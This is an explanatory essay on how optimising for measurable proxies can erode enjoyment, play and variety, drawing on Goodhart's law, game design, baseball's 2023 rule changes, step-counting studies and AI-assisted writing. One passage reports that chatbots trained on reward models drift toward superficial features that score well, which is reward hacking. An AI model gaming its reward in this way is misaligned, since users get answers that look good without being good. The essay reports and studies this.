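# How optimising AI systems for measurable goals can strip out enjoyment, play and variety

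## What the worry is, and how optimisation can remove a good nobody measured

Optimisation is the search for the available option that scores highest on some stated quantity. A firm optimises when it looks for the cheapest supplier. Engineers build most modern AI systems by choosing a number and running a training procedure that adjusts the system to raise it. The number has to be something a machine can compute, and much of what people care about can't be computed. A long-standing worry in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want) is that optimising hard for what can be computed will remove the rest, likely including enjoyment, play and variety. Economists have raised similar worries.

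Suppose people value several things about an activity, and an AI system optimises a measurable quantity that leaves one of them out. The omitted thing will shrink, possibly to nothing, if the options that score best contain less of it and the search is strong enough to find those options. Often they contain less of it because it draws on the same time, space or money as the measured quantity. The loss can occur even though nobody wanted it and every reported number is improving. Without these conditions, the conclusion does not follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, also notes that some proxies stay harmless under optimisation, depending on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

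The worry about optimisation is narrower than the complaint that technology makes life dull. A games console is technology made for enjoyment, and a bad bonus scheme can spoil a job that involves no machines. The worry also doesn't imply that efficiency is bad, since a dishwasher, for example, frees time in the evening. Including the missing good in the calculation would resolve the worry, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who dislikes efficiency itself.

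When a family asks a phone for directions to the seaside, the navigation software (the *optimiser*) compares routes and returns the one with the fewest predicted minutes. Predicted minutes are the *objective*, the quantity that engineers built the software to improve. They are also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the family cares about, which is something like a good day out. The view from the coast road is an *unmeasured good* because nobody entered it into the software.

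Suppose the coast road takes 61 minutes and the motorway 60. The software returns the motorway, and the family loses the view to save one minute. A view ten times better would not have changed the answer, because the view doesn't affect the score. The risk of losing the view also depends on how thorough the search is. A driver who compares three routes on a paper map may end up on the coast road by luck, but software that compares every road in the region will return it only if it is the quickest. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues more generally that when a proxy omits features that matter to the goal, optimisation trades arbitrarily large losses in those features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy.

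### Why enjoyment, play and variety escape measurement

No instrument measures enjoyment directly. Researchers can ask people how they feel, which is slow and tends to interrupt the feeling, or they can infer it from behaviour, which is less reliable than it looks. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a study of failing proxies across neuroscience, economics and ecology, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) describe dopamine, popularly known as the brain's pleasure chemical, as one of the brain's proxies for value. According to the research they cite, dopamine drives wanting rather than liking. If that is right, a record of what someone chose is evidence of what they wanted at that moment, and only indirectly of whether they enjoyed it.

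Enjoyment also depends on circumstances. A song can be enjoyable the first time and tiresome by the fifth, and a puzzle that is fun on a free evening can be annoying in a queue. Maier and colleagues say that human preferences in general are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases implicit, so nobody can write them all into a formula.

Play is hard to measure for a distinct reason: people play for the sake of playing, so there is no product whose quantity could be used to judge how well it went. An observer can count goals, points or hours, but players pursue goals so that there can be a game, and a goalless match may still be the best of the season.

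Variety is easier to measure. Individual variety is how much the items one person encounters in a month differ from each other, and collective variety is the same measure for a whole population. Optimisation can still remove variety, because it is a property of a set of items, and a system that scores items one at a time doesn't measure it. For example, navigation software can correctly choose the quickest route each Saturday and still send a driver the same way every week.

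John and colleagues think designers can rarely drop the proxy and aim at the goal itself. Many goals can't be observed directly, or at least not in a form that anyone could reward. A perfect proxy would require a perfect forecast of every action's consequences. A system that has to choose consistently between any two options must rank them, which pushes it towards a single scale, however many factors go into that scale.

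### Goodhart's law and proxy failure

The general problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes that the familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later from Marilyn Strathern. The underlying mistake is to assume that a proxy M is safe to maximise because it correlates with a valued outcome V. M and V may rise and fall together across ordinary cases, but the policy that maximises M may still be a poor one for V.

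John and colleagues open with an example from 1902. French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid residents for every dead rat and later for every rat tail. Deliveries soared, but so did sightings of live rats without tails, and some residents began breeding rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

The paper describes the same structure in school testing, sales targets and mate choice among birds, and calls it proxy failure. A *regulator* with a goal rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy for that goal. Nobody needs to intend to cheat, and the agents need not be alive. In one example, the regulator is a social media company, the goal is entertainment, the proxy is clicks and time on the platform, and the agents are the videos.

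On their account, pressure towards failure arises when the score has consequences for the agents and many causal paths to the proxy partly bypass the goal. Some actions serve only the goal, some raise only the proxy, and some do both. The regulator rewards the proxy to encourage actions that do both, but this also encourages actions that raise only the proxy, which may displace those that serve only the goal. Actions that produce an unmeasured good belong to this last group. For a video company, one might be showing a clip that leaves a viewer content enough to put the phone away.

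John and colleagues note that a proxy under pressure does not always fail. Some proxies have such a tight causal link to the goal that agents can't fake them. Some regulators are themselves under pressure, and those that keep using a bad proxy don't survive. John and colleagues also suspect that proxies fail more often in more complex systems, but they say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

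Goodhart's law covers more than one mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), an announcement of their work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates them with height and basketball:

- Regressional: whoever selects for a high score on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who in MIRI's example stands 6'3".
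- Extremal: at extreme values the measure can leave the range in which its link to the goal held. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: measure and goal go together without the measure producing the goal, so a push on the measure leaves the goal where it was. Somebody who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball.
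- Adversarial: people with other aims learn what the measure is and arrange to score well on it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable but fairly mild by itself. In the simplest model, the score is the goal plus random noise (M = G + noise), and choosing a higher M still raises G on average, though by less than the score suggests. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, denies that this counts as Goodhart's law. For enjoyment or variety to fall, rather than rise less than expected, one of the other mechanisms usually has to be at work. Extremal Goodhart is the likely cause when a powerful optimiser pushes a score far beyond the range in which anyone checked it.

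How bad things get depends on the gap between proxy and goal, ξ = M − G. Maier and colleagues summarise recent theorems in which the result depends on the tails of G and ξ, meaning how readily each takes very large values. If G has the heavier tail, selecting for high M keeps helping. As the tail of ξ grows heavier by comparison, M first becomes useless as a guide among the top scorers and then harmful, so that further optimisation lowers G. Optimising into that harmful range is called *over-optimisation*. Maier and colleagues think it is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves free. This is their judgement. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions, and they concede that nobody can inspect the tails of a goal that nobody can write down. By contrast, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*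 (2026) concludes that, under its assumptions, even a crude proxy can improve on the present state of affairs if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough.

### Two AI systems that run on proxies

A recommender is the software that picks what appears next in a social feed, a video site or a music app. In a typical social feed it predicts, for each candidate post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and ranks the posts by their totals:

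score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Twitter published a formula of this kind in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* calls this a first for a major platform. Twitter, now X, released code in January 2026 that removes hand-engineered features, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The final score is still a weighted combination of engagement predictions, according to xAI's documentation, *X algorithm*.

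*Engagement* here means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. Platforms have larger aims, such as advertising revenue and users who are happy enough to return. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that there is no good way to use those aims to choose one post for one person at one moment, whereas engagement gives feedback on every post. Companies do notice when such a proxy goes wrong. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, but this filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, so it switched to expected watch time, which is another proxy.

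Chatbots are trained differently. Developers first train a language model to continue text. They then collect people's ratings of its answers, train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model until its answers score highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the score can also come from other AI systems' ratings or automatic checks. It reports that a high score goes with real quality early in training, but that under further optimisation, superficial features that merely tend to accompany quality come to dominate. Enjoyment influences either kind of system only to the extent that it shows up in a click or a rating.

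### Four ways to lose the good

Goodhart's law explains why a score can stop being informative, but it explains less about how optimisation removes enjoyment. This could happen in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

The simplest way optimisation can remove an unmeasured good is by diverting resources from it. A school that depends on its test results shortens break to fit in more practice papers, even if nobody dislikes break. Theorems on incomplete objectives describe this case, and *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite set of evaluation signals must under-invest in the qualities those signals omit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) connects such results with Eliezer Yudkowsky's fragility of value thesis, which holds that a world optimised for a slightly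 wrong version of human values could be worth very little. For the school, at least, the remedy is easy to describe. It can guarantee a minimum amount of break or measure break time alongside test results.

Guaranteed time does not help people who have adopted the measure as their own goal, a change the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. For example, a runner buys a watch because she likes running, but within a year she has come to care about getting good numbers instead. She runs as much as before and has lost no time or money, but her old pleasure may not return even if she throws the watch away.

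Optimisation can also remove enjoyment when the measure is sound and the result is as good as promised, because the enjoyable part was producing it. If a machine bakes bread as good as a home baker's, people who wanted bread are better off, but those who liked kneading lose their practical reason to do it. Goodhart's law does not cover this case, since no proxy has failed. How much anyone loses depends on whether people carry on for pleasure, as many home bakers do in towns with excellent bakeries, and evidence is needed to establish whether they do.

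Competition can also remove a good that every competitor would like to keep. If one café lets its customers linger and its rival turns tables faster, the rival can pay a higher rent. John and colleagues mostly treat market selection as a limit on proxy failure, because a firm whose internal targets drift too far from profit loses money and may go bankrupt. They add that profit is itself only a proxy for welfare. Market selection therefore gives some protection to pleasures that customers will pay for, but none to those that never affect revenue. The café owner needs a rule that also binds her rival, however much she cares about her customers. Organised sports, unlike most markets, have someone whose job is to write such rules.

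## Games and baseball: players and teams who optimise the fun away

Video game designers have found that players will use a game's rules in ways that make it less fun for them. "Given the opportunity, players will optimize the fun out of a game," wrote Soren Johnson, a designer on the *Civilization* series of strategy games, in Game Developer's *Water Finds a Crack* (2011). He based this on what he and his colleagues had seen players do, and he didn't measure anyone's enjoyment. Video games are still convenient for studying the problem, because their designers have written down what players gain and lose with every move.

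### A dull strategy that beats the others

In *Civilization III*, the player runs an empire whose cities build things with production points called hammers. Chopping down a forest gives the nearest city 10 hammers, and after a certain discovery, workers can also replant forests. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they reward a player who puts a worker on every tile in the empire to plant a forest, chop it down and plant it again. Johnson calls the process mind-numbing and says it killed the fun for people who wanted to play as well as they could.

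A bigger problem, which players nicknamed "infinite city sleaze", had been in the series from the beginning. Each citizen works one tile of land, and every city also works its home tile without needing a citizen. An empire of 100 citizens therefore works 150 tiles if it has 50 cities, but only 105 if it has five. Other bonuses came per city too, so the best plan was to found as many cities as possible. This made the highest difficulty level trivially easy and left the player with perhaps a hundred cities to manage. According to Johnson, people who did it knew they were breaking the game and often couldn't stop.

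For *Civilization IV*, the designers gave each city a maintenance cost that rose with the total number of cities. The total cost therefore grew faster than the bonuses, and a player who expanded too early wrecked their economy. Players could still build small cities, but the change in what they gained from them made the number to build a real decision again. Johnson thinks a game is at its best when a choice is right in some circumstances and wrong in others, with a wide grey area between.

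Another fix removed a chore without penalising anyone. In the earlier games, a civilisation that made 21 research points a turn would put 105 points into a technology that needed 100 and lose the extra five. Food and hammers worked similarly, so careful players visited every city on every turn to rearrange its citizens and avoid waste. *Civilization IV* carries the surplus over to the next item, so players gain much less from this micromanagement.

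### Why boredom doesn't stop them

Johnson argues that people who play for fun carry on with strategies that bore them partly because they undervalue their own time. The role-playing game *Morrowind* raises a skill whenever the player uses it, so many players spent hours running into a wall to improve their Athletics. Safe rewards feel good at first, and the fun fades so gradually that there is no obvious moment to stop. Players also can't forget an exploit once they know it. In multiplayer games the pressure is stronger, because anyone who declines to micromanage falls behind the people who do.

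Matthew Gallant, a systems designer at the studio Naughty Dog, offers a different explanation in gangles.ca's *Thwarting Boring Tactics*. He played the stealth game *Dishonored* by reloading a saved game over and over until he had a near-perfect run. He finished it without killing anyone or using the dozens of combat tools its designers had built. Gallant thinks people choose a style of play that fits their idea of who they are, and that boredom does little to change that choice. *Deathloop*, by the same developer, lets players save only between levels, so when his plans went wrong he had to improvise, and he had a blast. This is one man's experience, but a record of his choices throughout *Dishonored* would have been a poor guide to what he would enjoy.

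Raph Koster, another game designer, is more pessimistic. In *A Theory of Fun*, which Johnson quotes at the head of his column, Koster argues that games exist to teach people which choices to make. The fun comes from learning a pattern and ends once the player has mastered it, so games are destined to become boring. On this view, an exploit spoils a game by ending the learning early. Someone who farms forests has nothing left to work out after the first few. But the theory also implies that even a game with no exploits will eventually go stale, so repairing a bad rule only delays the boredom.

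One response is to keep changing the rules. *When Players Make the Rules* (Pihl, 2012) describes how Blizzard, the company behind the strategy game *StarCraft II*, alters them slightly whenever one approach becomes too dominant, so the whole community has to work out again how to play. Koster's theory fits this well, but it is less suited to pleasures that don't depend on learning, such as company or a good story, which may last after players have mastered the game.

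### Players who like optimising

Plenty of people enjoy optimising, though, and for some of them it is the reason to play. In his Game Developer column, Johnson gives the example of *Super Mario Bros.*, where players can bounce a turtle shell against a staircase to collect endless extra lives. The developers put the trick in on purpose, and he thinks finding and exploiting such a loophole can give a player a unique sense of mastery. He also concedes that the city-by-city fiddling in *Civilization* was a somewhat interesting game of its own. Gallant says his bloodless run through *Dishonored* was rewarding in its own way.

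Johnson also once misjudged what players wanted. People used to reload *Civilization III* whenever a battle went badly, which could make the game very slow. His team changed the saved file so that a replayed battle would always end the same way. Some players were grateful to lose the temptation, but many others were annoyed, and a few accused the game of cheating. The team eventually made the fixed outcomes an option, turned on by default.

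So Johnson's sentence is too strong as a general law. Looking for the best strategy is often the fun part, as Koster's theory predicts. The fun goes when players find a strategy that beats every other in all circumstances and is tedious to carry out. Designers also can't easily tell a contented perfectionist from a miserable one from the outside, which is a good reason to offer a choice. Choice helps less when people play against each other, because a player who gives up an exploit still faces opponents who use it.

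### What analytics did to baseball

Professional teams are in that position all season. Unlike with Johnson's players, the people doing the optimising are paid to win, and it is mostly the spectators who get bored.

In baseball a pitcher throws to a batter, who tries to hit the ball and run round four bases. Most of the running, catching and throwing happens when the batter puts the ball in play, and little happens in the field when he strikes out (fails on three strikes) or walks (goes to first base for free after four bad pitches). Teams that studied the statistics came to prefer patient, powerful hitters, who walk a lot and hit home runs, over players who reliably make contact. NBC Sports Chicago's *How Epstein, MLB can address ‘entertainment value’ problem* gives the example of DJ LeMahieu, a contact hitter whom the Chicago Cubs sent to Colorado after Theo Epstein took over their baseball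 operations. Fielding teams also learned to crowd their infielders onto the side where a batter usually hits, a tactic called the shift.

The results show in the sport's records. Strikeouts reached 42,823 in 2019, the twelfth record season in a row. By 2022 the batting average, the share of official attempts that produce a hit, had fallen to .243, the lowest since 1968. The average game also grew longer, passing three hours for the first time in 2016 and reaching 3 hours 10 minutes in 2021. It is harder to say how much of the extra length came from analytics. Patient hitters probably lead to more pitches, but games also run longer when players dawdle.

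Epstein was one of the most successful executives who ran teams this way. He built the Boston Red Sox team that won the championship in 2004 and the Cubs team that won in 2016, the Cubs' first title in 108 years. When he left the Cubs in 2020, he said that executives like him had "unwittingly had a negative impact on the aesthetic value of the game" and on its entertainment value, as Adler reports in *Theo Epstein hired as consultant for commissioner's office*. He wanted to see the ball in play more often. This was his opinion, not a measurement, but it carries some weight because he was criticising the methods that had made his name. A columnist in the Daily Herald replied that nobody could blame him for seeking an edge, and that Cubs and Red Sox fans wouldn't complain. Part of the difficulty is that fans may want a livelier sport and still want their own team to do whatever wins.

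### The 2023 rules, and how they have held up

In 2023 Major League Baseball (MLB), the top North American league, changed three rules. A pitch clock gave the pitcher 15 seconds to throw, or 20 with runners on base, and umpires penalised a late pitcher with a ball and a late batter with a strike. Teams had to keep two infielders on each side of second base, which ruled out the full shift. The bases grew from 15 to 18 inches square, which shortened the distance from first to second and from second to third by 4½ inches. That made it a little easier to steal a base (run to the next one without waiting for a hit).

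The figures below come from AP's *MLB sees a 24-minute decrease in game time to 2:40* (2023) and the league's season summary, MLB (2023).

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Average nine-inning game | 3 h 04 min | 2 h 40 min |
| Stolen bases | 2,486 | 3,503 |
| Successful steal attempts | 75.4% | 80.2% |
| Runs per game | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Batting average | .243 | .248 |
| Strikeouts | 40,812 | 41,844 |
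| Attendance | 64.6 million | 70.7 million |

The pitch clock almost certainly caused the fall in game length. After rising gradually for years, the average dropped by 24 minutes in one season, and the number of games lasting three and a half hours or more fell from 390 in 2021 to nine. INFORMS (2025), an article on baseball analytics from a society for operations research, finds no significant change in strikeout or walk rates. If so, the clock mostly removed waiting, and the contest between pitcher and batter changed little.

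Attendance is weaker evidence. The league changed its schedule in the same year, crowds may still have been recovering from the pandemic, and people who buy tickets don't always enjoy the game. The league also reports that 17% more games on its streaming service were watched to the end, but people would probably finish more games if they were shorter, even if nobody liked them better. The 9% rise in total viewing time is stronger evidence because each game was shorter, though some of the rise could have come from more people signing up for streaming.

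By 2026 the record was mixed. AP's *MLB attendance rises for 4th straight year to 71.75 million* (2026) reports the highest total since 2017. However, the Tampa Bay Rays drew about 628,000 more people than in 2025, when hurricane damage to their stadium had forced them to play in a small training ground. The whole league gained only about 350,000, so the combined attendance of the other 29 teams fell. Diario Libre's *La MLB logra su cuarto año en ascenso en fanaticada promedio* (2026) reports that fans still welcome the pitch clock, but warns that a labour dispute threatens the 2027 season. Average crowds took twelve seasons to recover from the 1994 strike, so some things affect attendance much more than the pace of play does.

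The limit on shifts has done less. KSL's *The fast get faster*, a report on the 2026 season, says the limit has had little effect and that the batting average is back down to .244. The league had restricted only one of the several ways teams could prevent hits, and pitchers have kept getting faster. The average fastball reached 94.8 mph, a record for the sixth season in a row, and pitchers threw 5,687 pitches at 100 mph or more, up from 214 in 2008.

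The clock was harder to get round because it limits the waiting itself. Still, before the 2023 play-offs the Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto was thinking about using extra visits to the pitcher's mound to slow the game down. Game designers face the same problem. Gallant explains on gangles.ca that enemies in Naughty Dog's *Uncharted* games throw grenades at players who stay in one spot for too long, because hiding is safe and dull. But players driven out of hiding may charge straight at the enemy, which is also dull. In *The Last of Us*, where charging was a particular concern, the designers made enemies almost perfectly accurate against anyone running directly at them from within about 15 metres.

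### Why the teams couldn't fix it themselves

Pihl describes players who were stuck in a pattern of play on Crossfire, a popular map in the shooting game *Call of Duty 4: Modern Warfare*. The two teams start at opposite ends with a low wall between them. Somebody discovered that a grenade thrown blindly over the wall sometimes killed an opponent. The throw took no skill, and players lost very little by trying it. The game showed victims a replay of the moments before their death, which was meant to discourage such behaviour, but victims learned the trick from it. Before long both teams were throwing grenades for the first 20 seconds, and chance decided who got to play.

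Pihl calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the others do, though everyone would be better off if nobody defected. Everyone would have enjoyed Crossfire more without the grenades, but once most people stopped, the next person to throw one would have gained a lot. Match hosts tried to expel offenders but couldn't keep up. Changing the map would have solved the problem, but it cost too much.

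A baseball team faced a similar choice. If it had signed contact hitters to please fans, it would probably have lost more games, which might also have driven some fans away. One team wins each game under any set of rules, so the league can ban a tactic for everyone without caring who wins, and it has a financial interest in keeping fans entertained. It could also impose the pitch clock over the objections of the players' union.

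The league's rule-makers include a committee of team owners, each of whom wants to win. Together, though, they can adopt the kind of rule the café owner needed, one that binds every competitor. In January 2021 MLB hired Epstein to work with that committee and with league and club analysts on the likely effects of possible rule changes. Much of the expertise that had made the game duller could now be used to make it livelier, because the analysts had a different objective.

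A program built only to win a game can't make that change for itself. Lantz, in *How to play a game*, compares the strongest Go programs to a printed card that lists the best move for every hand of blackjack. The card is an excellent strategy, but it can't tell blackjack from gin rummy or notice that it is losing. He points out that amateurs could beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with a simple trick that researchers had found, and that the human developers had to notice and do something about it. He concludes that such programs don't play games at all. A friend objected that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and part of the disagreement is about the word "play". But a program can be very good at winning even if nothing in its objective measures whether the game is still interesting. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, finds classical chess "stressful and boring"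 and, unlike such a program, can choose to play something else.

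## What happens to enjoyment when an activity is tracked or handed to AI

Games use scores as part of play, but people have long walked, read and written stories without them. Now a watch can count a walker's steps and a chatbot can draft a story. These tools usually improve something measurable, such as how far people walk or how quickly they finish writing. Whether people enjoy the activity as much depends on things these measures leave out, such as why they walk and which parts of the writing they still do themselves.

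### Value capture

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a long European holiday that a relative of Nguyen's took with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but that the step count was clearer than anything else they had to weigh.

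Value capture, as he defines it, starts with someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit version of one of those values, usually simplified or turned into a number. They don't adapt this version to themselves, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. It still counts as capture if they chose it willingly, as many Fitbit buyers do.

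Using a number as a tool is different from being captured by it. Somebody who feels stiff and clumsy after years at a laptop might aim for a daily step count, then drop the target if her body feels no better after a few months. Nguyen doesn't call this capture, because the person still judges the target by her own idea of health. The difference can be hard to see, though. An academic may still say, sincerely, that she cares about truth and understanding while judging each of her articles by its citation count, and a survey of her values would not reveal the problem.

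Nguyen's main evidence comes from two sociologists, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings published by *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, American law schools had different missions, and applicants had to think about which one suited them. Afterwards, a school that focused on serving poor local communities, for example, dropped in the rankings and promptly lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their distinctive missions. Administrators could do this without changing their own values, because the rankings had left them little choice. But most prospective students seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake. If the rankings disappeared, the schools could go back to their missions, but many students would have to work out what they wanted for the first time.

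Nguyen argues that metrics leave so much out because institutions need numbers that stay stable, are easy to record and mean the same thing to people who have never met. A watch can count steps, but nobody knows how to make one that measures the calm of paddling a canoe across a lake. He accepts that metrics also have benefits, since clear goals motivate people and are easy to explain to others.

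In *The Score*, Nguyen asks why scores do so much less damage in games than elsewhere. A Kirkus review from the book's publication in January 2026 mentions that a friend advised him to savour the movement when rock climbing. Nguyen separates playing to win from trying to win for the sake of the struggle. A climber who only wanted to be at the top would take a lift if there was one, while a climber who enjoys the struggle would not. She still has to aim for the top, because nobody can savour a hard move without trying to make it. She can forget the goal once she gets down, but a step count is harder to forget because it starts again every morning. According to a review quoted on Penguin Random House's page for the book, Nguyen's view is that scoring systems that encourage invention in a board game tend to stifle people in an institution.

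It happened to Nguyen himself, according to the podcast 99% Invisible. Everyone around him talked about journal rankings, and though nobody told him to care about them, he came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing them. He grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession after ten years. Then he ignored the metrics and wrote about whatever made him curious. So capture can be reversible, at least for someone who notices it and can bear the risk.

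Value capture need not reduce anyone's enjoyment of life. John and Shelley may have had a wonderful holiday, and it was their companion who missed the opera. Nguyen mainly objects that people end up with values that don't fit them. Finding out whether counting also makes an activity less enjoyable requires experiments.

### What counting does to a walk or a book

Rewarding people for an activity they already enjoy can make them enjoy it less. In 1973 Lepper, Greene and Nisbett offered a reward for drawing to children who already liked to draw. When the children could later draw without a reward, they drew less. The usual explanation is that people infer from their own behaviour that they did the activity for the reward. Merely mentioning benefits can have a similar effect. In a later study, preschoolers who heard that carrots would make them good at counting found the carrots less tasty and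 ate fewer.

Etkin (2016) summarises this earlier work in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* and tested whether a count alone, with no reward attached, could have the same effect. She gave 105 students crayons and ten minutes to colour simple shapes. Their pay didn't depend on speed or quality. A randomly chosen group saw a counter that went up by one whenever they finished a shape. This group coloured more shapes than the others but said they enjoyed it less. They also used fewer colours, and independent judges rated their drawings as less creative.

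To test whether the counter had lowered enjoyment just by interrupting the activity, Etkin repeated the experiment with 160 people and showed the comparison group a random letter after each shape instead of a number. The people who saw the count still enjoyed the activity less.

Etkin lent students pedometers for a day. Some pedometers had their lids taped shut, and she told the students wearing them that she only wanted to know whether the device was comfortable. The other students could see their step counts. They walked more but enjoyed walking less, even when she told them that looking was optional. In the experiment that asked about mood, they also felt less happy and satisfied at the end of the day, scoring 4.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.18 for students with covered pedometers. The remaining three experiments used a book excerpt, with or without a running page count.

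| Activity | People | Amount done, without → with a count | Enjoyment (1–7), without → with a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring for 10 minutes | 105 | 6.9 → 8.7 shapes | 5.13 → 4.63 |
| Walking for a day, pedometer by choice | 91 | about 1,100 → 2,900 steps | 5.33 → 4.82 |
| Walking for a day | 100 | about 1,450 → 3,170 steps | 5.21 → 4.47 |
| Reading for 8 minutes | 310 | 13.4 → 16.1 pages | 5.97 → 5.19 |
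| Reading for 8 minutes, online | 236 | 10.6 → 12.6 pages | 5.64 → 5.27 |
| Reading for 8 minutes, looking optional | 66 | 14.4 → 16.7 pages | 5.37 → 4.68 |

Etkin analysed the logarithms of the step counts, and the table shows her averages converted back into steps. The enjoyment scores for the 310 readers cover only those who had heard nothing beforehand about what reading is for. The page counts for the online readers cover only those who didn't also have to memorise a number.

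Etkin thinks a count makes a pleasant activity feel like work. Her walkers rated walking as more like work when they could see their step count. She tested the idea further by telling some of the 310 readers that reading was fun and relaxing, and others that it was useful and educational. Among readers told it was fun, the count lowered enjoyment from 5.70 to 4.98. Those told it was useful enjoyed it less even without a count, at 5.18, and adding one made no reliable difference.

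In a further test with 300 people, Etkin asked half of them to read as many pages as they could. A page count lowered enjoyment for readers without this goal. It seemed to raise enjoyment for those with the goal, but the evidence for this was weak (p = .079). Counting may therefore make walking less enjoyable for someone who strolls for pleasure but suit someone who walks to get fit. Etkin also expects counting to do less harm when numbers are part of the activity, as in video games.

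The effect continued after the counting stopped. In the online experiment, Etkin removed the page numbers after eight minutes and let everyone read for two more. In those two minutes, people who had seen the numbers read less than the others (3.75 pages against 4.20). In the last experiment, she asked students whether they would like to keep reading, and 27% of those who could check their page count said yes (9 of 33), against 48% of the rest (16 of 33). Etkin gives p = .041 for this difference, but an ordinary chi-squared test gives about .08, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than she reports.

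It is also hard to believe that seeing a step count more than doubled a day's walking. Nearly all the students said they had worn the pedometer all day, but those with a taped lid had little reason to wear it carefully. Careless wearing would exaggerate the difference in steps, but it wouldn't explain the lower enjoyment. In the colouring and reading experiments the time was fixed, so doing more meant going faster, and people who skim a book may enjoy it less simply because they are skimming. Etkin found no link between steps and enjoyment among her walkers, but hurrying matters more in reading than in walking. Some of the individual results are also borderline (p = .062 for enjoyment of colouring, .057 for reading online). Still, enjoyment fell in all six experiments and the follow-up, across three activities, which would be surprising if counting had no effect.

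People don't seem to expect tracking to reduce their enjoyment. When Etkin offered to count the steps of 104 people, 88% wanted her to, and on average they expected the count to make walking more enjoyable. The popularity of trackers is therefore poor evidence that they make walking more enjoyable.

### Why people who track themselves may still be better off

Most people buy a tracker to get fitter, sleep better or lose weight, not to enjoy walking more, and it may help them do that. *Self‐quantification and consumer well‐being* (Jain, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) pooled 88 studies with 42,102 participants and found that tracking was associated with higher well-being on average. It also found one way tracking can do harm, which is that people who constantly measure their bodies may come to judge them more harshly. This lowers their self-esteem and takes away part of the benefit.

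The results behind the average vary widely. In one of the listed studies, people who monitored their steps had better mental health. In another, people felt worse after starting to use a sleep app, and a third found no difference in sleep between users and non-users of such apps. The benefits were larger for people who had used trackers before or who shared their data, and smaller in individualistic cultures.

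This is compatible with most of what Etkin found. Jain and colleagues count life satisfaction and quality of life as part of well-being, along with pleasure. A man who starts going out every evening to reach his step goal may be healthier and more content than when he sat at home, even if he enjoys each walk less than he would without the watch. The two findings do conflict over Etkin's students, who were less happy overall at the end of the day. One possible reason is that she recruited students whether or not they wanted to change anything, so counting made the activity less enjoyable for them without being of much use. Another is that comparisons between users and non-users can mislead, because contented people who look after their health may be more likely to buy a tracker.

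Pettinico and Milne (2017), in *Living by the numbers*, report that counting raises motivation in several areas of life, although older people are harder to convince of the benefits. They advise companies to build counting into products meant to change behaviour. But motivation to hit a target is different from intrinsic motivation, which is the wish to do something because it is enjoyable or interesting. Etkin's reading experiments suggest that some people might keep up an activity only while it is tracked. If a runner did this, a company looking at her weekly distance would see no sign of a problem until she stopped wearing her watch.

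### Handing the writing to AI

Handing a task to AI can cost people the part of the work they liked, as with the home baker and the bread machine.

Wu and colleagues, from Zhejiang University's School of Management, ran four studies with more than 3,500 participants. People wrote Facebook posts, brainstormed and drafted emails with and without generative AI, and the researchers measured their performance, sense of control and intrinsic motivation, according to Advisory Board's *The pros and cons of using generative AI at work* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that AI made people more productive but less motivated and more bored. The researchers don't recommend giving up AI. They suggest, for example, that a manager writing a performance review should let the AI draft an outline and then write the review herself.

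Their advice assumes that it matters which part of a task a person keeps. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested this with 285 students. On the first day, every student wrote a 1,000-word story unaided. On the second day, they wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5, in one of three randomly assigned groups. In the approval group, the AI came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited the story, and students could only accept or reject what it produced. In the outline group, students supplied the idea and the outline, and the AI drafted and edited the story. In the copilot group, students and AI worked together from start to finish.

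Students in the approval group were less satisfied with the process than the others. They also felt less free to do what they wanted, and their rating of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 on the first day to 4.31 on the second. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". In essays written afterwards, they expressed less pride in the result. Readers rated their AI-assisted stories less interesting (4.72) than those the same students had written unaided (4.96). The outline and copilot groups showed no such fall, and they rated the process higher than writing alone on some measures.

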